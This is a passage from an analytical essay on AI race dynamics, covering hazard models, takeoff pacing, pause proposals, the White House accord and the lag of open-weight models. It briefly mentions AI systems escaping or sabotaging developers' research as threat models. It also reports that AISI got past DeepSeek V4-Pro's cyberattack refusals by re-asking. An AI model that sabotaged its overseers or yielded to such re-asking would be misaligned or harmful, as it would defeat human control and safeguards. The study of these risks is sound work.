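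Delay can reduce state hazard too, if most of it comes from the most capable systems. If developers slow down by 1 percent, they spend 1 percent longer at each level of capability, but they also reach each level 1 percent later. For a level they would otherwise reach in month 30, the delay is 0.3 months. If safety learning cuts the hazard by 5 percent a month, this delay cuts it by 1.5 percent, which outweighs the 1 percent longer exposure. At that rate of learning, slowing down reduces the state hazard of levels reached after month 20 and increases it for earlier levels.

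### Why faster progress could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner use state hazard to argue for faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced the world's technology is. Moving through every level twice as fast halves the time spent at each, and therefore the cumulative hazard. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it eventually becomes safe, faster progress brings safety sooner. Stopping is the worst choice, because the existing hazard then lasts forever.

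They add that growth makes people richer, and that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise for a while and then fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last.

This argument applies to speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative hazard is 2, which means an 86 percent risk of catastrophe. If A grows faster, as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. An AI race looks more like the counterexample, since competition speeds up the systems without necessarily speeding up safety research.

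Faster progress does not change a pure step hazard if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. But it increases the total hazard if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, just as a lorry is more likely to explode if it hits the same bumps at twice the speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a newer version of the paper, quotes a passage about this case. For example, if the hazard rate rises with the square of the pace, running the same experiments over 36 months instead of 18 halves the step hazard from 0.36 to 0.18 and reduces the risk from 30 to 16 percent.

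The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), still finds that the safest growth rate is typically above zero. That counts against a permanent halt, but not against slowing one dangerous technology.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan's model includes both hazards, and safety knowledge can reduce them. It covers a takeoff period in which AI capability rises from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company builds its own systems and adds its own hazard.

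A company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent. The company chooses the share for capability research, x, once and for all. Its capability then grows at

speed = φ × √(xK),

where K is its total computing power, which doubles every six months, and φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold during the takeoff because AI helps with the work. Cutting research delays the finish by less than one might expect. Halving x from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

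When all the companies advance together, the industry's hazard rate is

(h + k × speed) × exp(−S),

where h is the state hazard of systems at the current capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main example, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which reduces both hazards to 36 percent of what they would otherwise be. During a pause the speed is 0, so only the state hazard remains.

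### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard. At the racing pace, the extra safety knowledge gained in that month lowers the hazard by about 0.108, while the longer exposure to dangerous systems raises it by about 0.026. The net reduction, V, is 0.083, or 8.3 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). That month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

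The companies should accept another month of delay if V is above a certain hurdle, which depends on who decides.

If a common rule makes every developer slow down by a month, none of them gains or loses ground, so the only cost is that profits arrive a month later. To be worthwhile, the delay must bring a benefit greater than the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.25 percent in the example.

A company that slows down alone removes only its own part of the hazard, which is V/N if there are N companies, but still bears the full loss from waiting. Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the company would wait only if V/N were above r. V would therefore have to exceed Nr, which is 0.75 percent with three companies.

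Speed does affect the prize, however. When three companies are level, a month's lead raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times everything the company can expect to get, so the lead is worth 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. Together with the discount rate, that makes 2.75 percent a month, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of about 8.3 percent. In general, the hurdle for a racing company is

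Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075 here) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). This hurdle is 33 times the one under a common rule.

V falls as the takeoff gets longer, because less hazard is left to remove. Racing companies stop slowing down when V falls to 8.3 percent, and companies under a common rule continue until it falls to 0.25 percent:

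| Arrangement | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies decide separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent still allows substantial research, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is larger than all the computing power the companies had at the start.

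The first year of delay lowers the risk by 28 points. The next 39 months lower it by another 41 points, which is still a large reduction but a smaller one per month.

Gan attributes most of the haste to the prize. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the danger it created, that alone would lower the racing risk to 33 percent, and the prize would account for only 39 percent of the gap. Each cause magnifies the other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept much more of it for the same prize. Gan's average over both orders, 65 percent, is a fairer estimate of the prize's share than 91 percent.

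### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan's model assumes that a racing takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. Gan took these figures and the number of companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offered the numbers only "for the sake of example".

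The AI Futures Project also guessed that strict regulation of risk could lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan uses this guess to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would have the same effect if computing power did not grow during the pause. This is a strong assumption, because the regulation would do more than give safety researchers extra time.

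Gan gives the two hazards equal weight and assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range and that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. Gan then sets κ so that 50 percent is their best choice. The model therefore can't show that companies would race at this speed, only how different a common rule would be if they did.

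A common rule still lowers the risk under several other values of these inputs. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The hurdle for a racing company is then about 7 times the common one, and the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4 percent.

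Safety learning matters more than any of these. Without it, V is negative at every research share, so delay only adds exposure, and companies wouldn't slow down either in a race or under a common rule. Delay also adds risk if all the danger is a constant state hazard, even with safety learning at a steady rate. A shorter takeoff also makes delay less valuable, because the same danger is spread over fewer months. If takeoff at full speed lasts 9 months, the exposure from an extra month rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the benefit from safety knowledge stays at about 11 percent.

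### The case for finishing quickly

Gan's common rule maximises the companies' own expected payoff. It leaves out the other dangers the world faces before AI arrives and the people who would die in that time.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the background risk of other disasters. In the model, the best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe outcome falls to the yearly risk of other disasters. For example, if another year would raise that chance from 80 to 81 percent, a proportional gain of 1.25 percent, it is worth waiting as long as the risk from other disasters is below 1.25 percent a year.

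Most estimates of the background hazard are far lower. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point and add only 0.0001 points of risk from natural disasters. Delay still reduces total risk when nuclear war and climate change are included. But the comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which may be the best reason to want advanced AI sooner. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom also judged the background hazard low compared with the step risk from AI, and so doubted that faster computer hardware was desirable.

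The case for speed is stronger for people who are alive today. Bostrom (2026) considers only their interests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence could cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which is more than 40.

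That threshold compares launching now with never launching. A race to finish first involves choosing between launching sooner and launching later, which Bostrom analyses with a second model where safety improves over time. In that model, it is best to launch at once if the initial risk is low and to wait if it is higher, typically for less than ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research soon completes the safety work and slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait.

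Bostrom's assumptions imply a monthly hurdle like Gan's. If people have 40 years left to live on average, each year of delay reduces their chance of reaching the new era by about 2.5 percent, or about 0.2 percent a month. That is slightly below Gan's common hurdle of 0.25 percent. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year and assuming a much better life after success would raise Bostrom's hurdle to at most about 0.5 percent, still far below the racing hurdle of 8.3 percent. Bostrom and Gan thus disagree much less about how much people lose by waiting than their conclusions suggest. If Gan is right about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, the interests of people alive today justify a delay of several years.

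Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more limited. His note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the paper does not consider which timing would minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect which date is best. For somebody who cares about future generations as much as about people alive now, a delay of a few years is a very small loss compared with extinction.

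Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. People could lose patience with an early pause and refuse a later one that would do more good. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to existing AI systems, and that exposure is a state hazard.

### Growing computing power

Computing power may keep growing during a pause. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could allow a very fast takeoff once the pause ends.

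Gan's formulas can show how large this effect might be. Suppose all the companies stop capability research for the first 12 months of takeoff while their computing power continues to double every six months. When they resume, they need only 11 months to complete a takeoff that would have taken 18, so the year's pause delays the finish by about five months. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 52 percent, rather than to the 40 percent Gan assumes for a pause in which computing power doesn't grow.

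In this example, a pause loses about a third of its benefit but doesn't backfire, because the companies keep the safety knowledge they gained. It would be more likely to backfire if faster steps were more dangerous. Gan's model leaves out this possibility because it assigns a unit of capability the same step hazard however quickly a company gains it.

### Early or late delay

In many cases, Bostrom advises developing the dangerous system quickly, then pausing before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then slow down. The AI Futures Project also considers months late in development more valuable than earlier ones, because more capable AI can help with safety research.

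This advice depends on the type of hazard. In Bostrom's main model, the danger from the new system comes at launch, so keeping it undeployed puts no one at risk. If the system could escape or sabotage its developer's work while researchers studied it, the pause would carry a state hazard.

In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff gives a risk of 52 percent, while the same pause at the halfway point in capability gives 65 percent. When the late pause begins, the more capable systems have a state hazard of about 5 percent a month, over 20 times as high as at the start. The late pause would match the early one if safety research were about twice as productive during the late pause. Gan assumes the same productivity at every level of capability, whereas Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect it to rise. The best time for a pause therefore depends on how productivity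 changes with capability, which nobody has measured well.

Gan's 12-month common rule also adds most of its time early, with about 11 of the 12 extra months coming in the first half of the capability range. A constant limit on research slows the early part of takeoff most, which is one of the AI Futures Project's objections to such limits.

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of these ideas feared government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

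The AI Futures Project describes four ways to slow the frontier, and each works better against some hazards than others.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers. This stops step hazard but not state hazard, and it could increase state hazard by encouraging wider use of existing systems. A pause makes most sense if present systems are fairly safe and the next ones may not be.

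The next option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. This slows the steps and speeds up safety learning, so it suits a mixture of hazards. With these shares, Gan's formulas give a takeoff of 33 months and a risk of about 12 percent. That generously assumes safety research doesn't also improve capabilities. Regulators would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety work. No company could then gain an advantage by disguising capability research as safety research.

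Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones trained at least nine months earlier. This would slow the later part of takeoff most. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research inside a company, so it addresses one kind of state hazard.

The AI Futures Project considers limiting risk directly the best option if regulators can do this competently. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. Companies could then reduce either hazard in the cheapest way, for example by withdrawing a system that had misbehaved.

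A monthly limit on each company's risk doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the total risk would be 42 percent over 18 months and 87 percent over 69 months. If companies used their whole allowance every month, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator would have to tighten the monthly limit over time or cap the total risk for the whole period.

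The possible delay also depends on who takes part. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a slowdown by the United States alone could provide about a year of delay at most. Gan's 47 percent is therefore a better guide for a national policy than the 6 percent, which would require more than four years of delay and probably an international agreement.

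### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and it has no penalties. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

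Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but in the model they would use part of the added safety to speed up. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. With the same safety share and the best common limit on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

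The prediction of a faster race is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. At those shares, the companies would have no computing power left for customers. They accept this in the model only because the model includes no income from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less.

The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. Good controls on systems already in use could reduce state hazard without slowing anyone down, and if most of the danger were state hazard, a limit on speed would matter less. The accord does less to reduce step hazard, because it doesn't limit how fast companies train new systems or require them to publish what the auditors find.

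Its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could discuss a common pace at those meetings, but competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but should not assume that exempting safety and pace agreements would be harmless.

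## Systems deployed after the first one

A winner-only model leaves out the risk from systems deployed after the first. Suppose the first system is safe with probability 0.95, and four runners-up later deploy systems that are each safe with probability 0.90. If nobody stops them, all five systems are safe with probability 0.95 × 0.90⁴ = 0.62, so the total risk is 38 percent, compared with 5 percent in a winner-only model.

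Now suppose that the first developer, if its own system is safe, has a 90 percent chance of stopping all four runners-up. The total risk is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.90⁴) = 0.083,

or about 8 percent. In this example, stopping the runners-up matters far more than perfecting the first system. If the first system were certain to be safe but nobody stopped the others, the risk would still be 34 percent.

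### How many runners-up there are

The benefit of being able to stop the runners-up grows with their number:

| Runners-up | Risk if nobody stops them | Risk with a 90% chance of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 13.3% |

These figures assume that each system fails independently of the others. If all four runners-up copied the same method, so that their systems were either all safe or all unsafe, the risk without any prevention would be 14.5 percent instead of 37.7 percent.

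There can also be many more runners-up than developers. If a developer publishes its system for anyone to run, every user becomes a possible source of catastrophe. Ten thousand users who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe add about as much risk as one runner-up with a 10 percent chance.

### What the first developer can do

A first developer with a decisive strategic advantage could forbid later systems. One with a smaller lead could still use its system to protect people, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in software before a runner-up's system can exploit them. If such protection made half of the runners-up's failures harmless, the risk in the main example would fall from 38 to 23 percent.

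Sharing safety methods would have the same effect if it halved the chance that each runner-up's system fails. But it could also lead more developers to deploy. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, better safety leads the laggard to do so. If sharing halved the failure rate but raised the number of runners-up from four to eight, the risk would be 37 percent, almost the same as before.

All of this takes time, so the lag between the first system and the next ones matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the first developer needs six months on average to build a defence that stops all four runners-up, with the same chance of success in every month. Suppose also that the runners-up all deploy at once:

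| Lag | Chance that the defence is ready | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 22% | 30% |
| 3 months | 39% | 25% |
| 6 months | 63% | 17% |
| 12 months | 86% | 9% |

A leader could therefore lower the total risk by hurrying, which is impossible in the Armstrong model. If hurrying cut its own system's chance of being safe from 0.95 to 0.90 but extended a three-month lag to six months, the total risk would fall from 25 to 21 percent. Hurrying lowers the risk only if it adds at least six weeks or so to the lag and the leader uses that time to work on a defence. Any developer that considers its rivals careless would find this argument tempting, but if they all act on it, nobody's lag grows.

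### When the loser's precautions count

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their two-state model to let the loser affect safety too. They point out that real races often proceed through a series of tests. The United States, for example, failed a satellite test in December 1957 before it succeeded. If every test carries some risk, the loser's tests matter as well as the winner's.

In the extension, the probability of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the two states' precautions. The winner's precautions have a weight of γ, which is between one half and 1, and the loser's have a weight of 1 − γ. If neither state knows its capability, each chooses precautions of

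s = μ × (1 − (1 − γ)e) / (2eq),

with a ceiling of 1. Apart from the bracket, this is the formula from the base model, where μ is the maximum capability, e is enmity and q depends on luck.

The bracket measures how much a state suffers from its own carelessness. Suppose it cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε. In the half of races it wins, this raises the risk of disaster by γε. In the half it loses, the risk rises by (1 − γ)ε, but the state minds this less because a disaster would only spoil its rival's victory, which it values at 1 − e. The larger the loser's weight, the larger the share of the benefit from a state's precautions that goes to its rival, so the state takes fewer of them.

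Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it to air pollution. People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped pay for it, so they tend to provide too little of it. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the explanation that a country keeps more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

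With the values from their main simulation, a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the formula gives these risks:

| Loser's weight | Risk at a decisiveness of 5 | Risk at a decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 51% |

The effect depends on enmity. If enmity were 0, each state would value its rival's safe victory as much as its own, so the bracket would equal 1 for any weights.

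If each state knows only its own capability, giving the loser more weight also raises the risk because the loser is weaker and less careful. In the earlier example with a μ of 2, an enmity of 1 and no luck, the winner's precautions average two-thirds and the loser's average one-third. When only the winner's precautions count, the risk is 33 percent. Giving both states equal weight would raise it to 50 percent even if neither changed its behaviour. The public-good effect then reduces each state's precautions from a half to a third of its capability, which raises the risk to 67 percent.

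At lower levels of enmity, weak states take more care because their precautions matter to them even when they lose. The least careful states are now the moderately strong ones, which are more likely to win. When capabilities are public, simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues again show that risk rises with the loser's weight. If the weights are nearly equal and the race is very decisive, the race can become extremely dangerous even at fairly low enmity.

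Much of this depends on taking an average, in which one state's care can make up for the other's carelessness, and a larger weight for the loser means a smaller one for the winner. In the example with four runners-up, every system has to be safe, so the overall probability of safety is the product of the systems' individual probabilities. A state that cuts its precautions then endangers itself in every race, including those it loses.

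For two states that know nobody's capability, with no luck and both systems always in use, precautions become μ(2 − e)/(2e). With a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this changes the result considerably:

| What determines safety | Each state's precautions | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's system alone | 0.80 | 20% |
| An equal average of both | 0.44 | 56% |
| Both systems have to be safe | 0.88 | 23% |

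In the last row, the states are more careful than under winner-only risk, but the total risk is slightly higher because two systems can fail. With a μ of 0.72 and an enmity of 0.5, the extra care would reduce the risk from 28 percent to 0. The conclusion that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser matters more therefore holds for shared responsibility, but not always when the loser's system is an additional danger.

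### A game of building or pausing

These models assume that both states keep racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, examines when both sides would choose not to build superintelligence.

Winning with an aligned system, one that does what its builders intend, is worth W. Losing to a rival's aligned system is worth L, which is negative, and doom is worth D, which is usually much worse. If neither side builds, both get 0. The winner's system causes doom with probability p. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win, and the post assumes that a winner gains exactly as much as a loser loses, so that L = −W. One side's expected payoffs are then:

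| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − p)L + pD |
| Build | (1 − p)W + pD | pD |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better than building when (1 − p)W + pD is below 0, which means

p > W/(W + |D|).

When W is 1 and D is −9, the threshold is 10 percent. It falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and reaches 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The threshold does not depend on L, so the fear of losing cannot make mutual pausing unstable.

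The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to do what the other does. When p is 20 percent, for example, a side whose rival pauses gets a payoff of 0 from pausing and −1.0 from building. If the rival builds, that side gets −2.6 from pausing and −1.8 from building, so it does better to build too.

Above the threshold, mutual pausing needs no punishment for cheating, but each side must be confident that the other will pause. With these payoffs, a side should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above (1 − p)/(9p), which is 90 percent when p is 11 percent and 44 percent when p is 20 percent. The post therefore treats verification as the hard part of an agreement. Root, by contrast, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would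 produce the most economic growth.

The result depends heavily on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. One reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner could use all the resources within reach for its own ends. Setting W, the value of winning, to 9 would raise the threshold from 10 to 50 percent. But the same reader doubted that real decision-makers weigh outcomes this way.

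### When the loser's system can cause doom too

The post assumes in a footnote that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Under that assumption, joining a race that a rival has already entered adds no danger, because the probability of doom is p whether one side builds or both do. The philosophy teacher told a reader that if a loser's misaligned system could still cause doom, then for a range of high values of p, pausing might be the best choice whatever the rival did. Game theorists call a game with this structure a harmony game.

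The remark did not include a formula, but we can derive one by extending the game. Suppose each side's system is misaligned with probability p, independently of the other's. If the winner's system is aligned, a misaligned system built by the loser causes catastrophe with probability l.

Consider a side whose rival is certain to build. Its choice matters only if the winner's system is aligned, since otherwise doom follows anyway. If it pauses, it gets L. If it builds, it has an even chance of winning or losing, which averages 0, but the loser's system now causes doom with probability p × l. Pausing is therefore better if

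p × l × |D| > |L|.

With W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and l = 0.5, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does once p exceeds 1/4.5, or about 22 percent. Between 10 and 22 percent, the game is still a stag hunt. Above 22 percent, neither side needs to trust the other, because each would pause even if it knew its rival was building.

The threshold falls to 11 percent if l is 1 and rises to 44 percent if l is 0.25. If l is below one-ninth, pausing is never the better choice against a rival that builds. A winner with a 90 percent chance of stopping the loser's system would bring l down to 0.1 or less. Good protection after the race therefore makes any given race safer, but it also removes this reason to stay out.

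The extension also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If both sides used the same methods and their systems were always both aligned or both misaligned, the loser's system could never cause doom after the winner deployed an aligned one, and the original game would apply.

### How far behind the runners-up are

AI companies have not yet deployed anything like the decisive system in these race models, but researchers can measure how long other developers take to match each advance. The clearest data concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

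Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag has grown every day since. Raschka's figures for earlier releases include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so there is no obvious trend.

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses that index to compare models released since January 2026 and finds a lag of four months. Epoch's estimate the previous October was three months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests or tune models to them, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

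Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of spring 2026 at cyberattacks, one of the more dangerous abilities. *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The longest attack described has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The US government's testing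 centre, CAISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The leading laboratories are much closer to each other. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. Edwards and Emberson found that a gap of about 8 points corresponded to four months, so 3 points would be roughly six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some runners-up may be ahead of leading companies on particular measures. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another index in October, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and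 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53.

All these figures are for public models, so they may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company could use the time before a release to prepare defences.

### Using the lag to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them, monitor their use or ban users. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

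Later systems can also be cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with the closed models that performed similarly, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices make it easier for many people to run the same dangerous system.

A test by Epoch AI shows how protection can fail despite the lag. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from repairs that the browser's developers had written but that had not yet reached users. A repair therefore protects people only if they install it before an attacker exploits the weakness.

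This controlled test supports the view that a runner-up's system can do harm after others have built more capable ones, although a hacked browser is far less serious than a global catastrophe. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risk of misuse or loss of control depends on the safeguards each developer adopts.

### Will automated research widen the gaps?

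AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which could extend the leaders' advantage. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, which would then help build better successors. The paper warns that this could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

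Computing power may strengthen this effect, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese developer with a model as good as an American rival's might therefore be able to run far fewer copies of it.

The opposing view is that followers will keep up because they can automate their research too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since their developers need revenue to pay for further progress. The one technical threat it identifies is that closed companies could train their models directly on user feedback. Elsewhere, Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more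 valuable tasks possible, so the gap would last but not necessarily grow.

The lag in months has not clearly grown so far. Epoch's average was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December was about three. Over a similar period, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so at least some followers must have sped up too.

When every developer speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. That would help a first developer whose defence depended on having a much more capable system, for example to detect and block a rival's attacks. It would help much less if the defence depended on people installing updates, factories producing vaccines or governments negotiating a treaty, because those would still take about as long.

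The first developer's lead may be too short if safety research takes years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If the first developer used its whole lead to make its own system safe, it would have no time left to build a defence against the next system.

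## Learning how dangerous a technology is by running it

Most of the race models above assume that developers know the hazard rate. They may not know it for an untried technology, and one way to find out is to run it and see whether anything goes wrong. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation, in which several players choose how much to try a risky option and all see the results.

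### What a quiet period reveals

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, in which case each developer running it causes disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. Otherwise it is harmless. If n developers run a dangerous technology for t years, the chance that nothing goes wrong is exp(−0.2nt). A harmless technology is certain to stay quiet. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after t quiet years are therefore

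initial odds × exp(−0.2nt).

Here the odds that the technology is dangerous start at 1 to 1. After two quiet years with one developer, they fall to 0.67 to 1, a probability of 40 percent. With three developers, they fall to 0.30 to 1, or 23 percent.

Three developers learn faster, but they are also more likely to cause a disaster first. The chance of a disaster within the two years is 0.5 × (1 − 0.67), or 16 percent, with one developer and 35 percent with three. In general,

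chance of disaster on the way = (initial belief − final belief) / (1 − final belief).

This formula does not include the number of developers, so lowering the belief from 50 to 10 percent carries the same 44 percent chance of disaster whether one developer does it in 11 years or three developers do it in less than four.

The calculation assumes that the technology stays the same. If developers replace their systems with more capable ones every few months, a year without a catastrophe from the old systems is weaker evidence about the new ones.

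### Breakdowns that players survive

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) models how players learn from accidents they survive. Its example is the aircraft industry's move to lighter lithium-ion batteries. After these batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350.

In the model, each of N players divides its effort between a safe option, which costs s per unit of time, and a risky one, which costs nothing unless it breaks down. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. In the simplest case, only a bad one breaks down, at rate λ, and each breakdown costs the player responsible h. The first breakdown proves that the option is bad, and all the players switch permanently to the safe one.

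If the players cooperate and use the risky option until something goes wrong, each has an average cost per unit of time of

p × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + s),

where p is the belief that the option is bad and r is the discount rate. The middle term discounts the cost for the wait until the first breakdown. The last term contains each player's share of the damage and the cost of playing safe afterwards. Cooperating players should use the risky option if this total is below s, which means that p must be below

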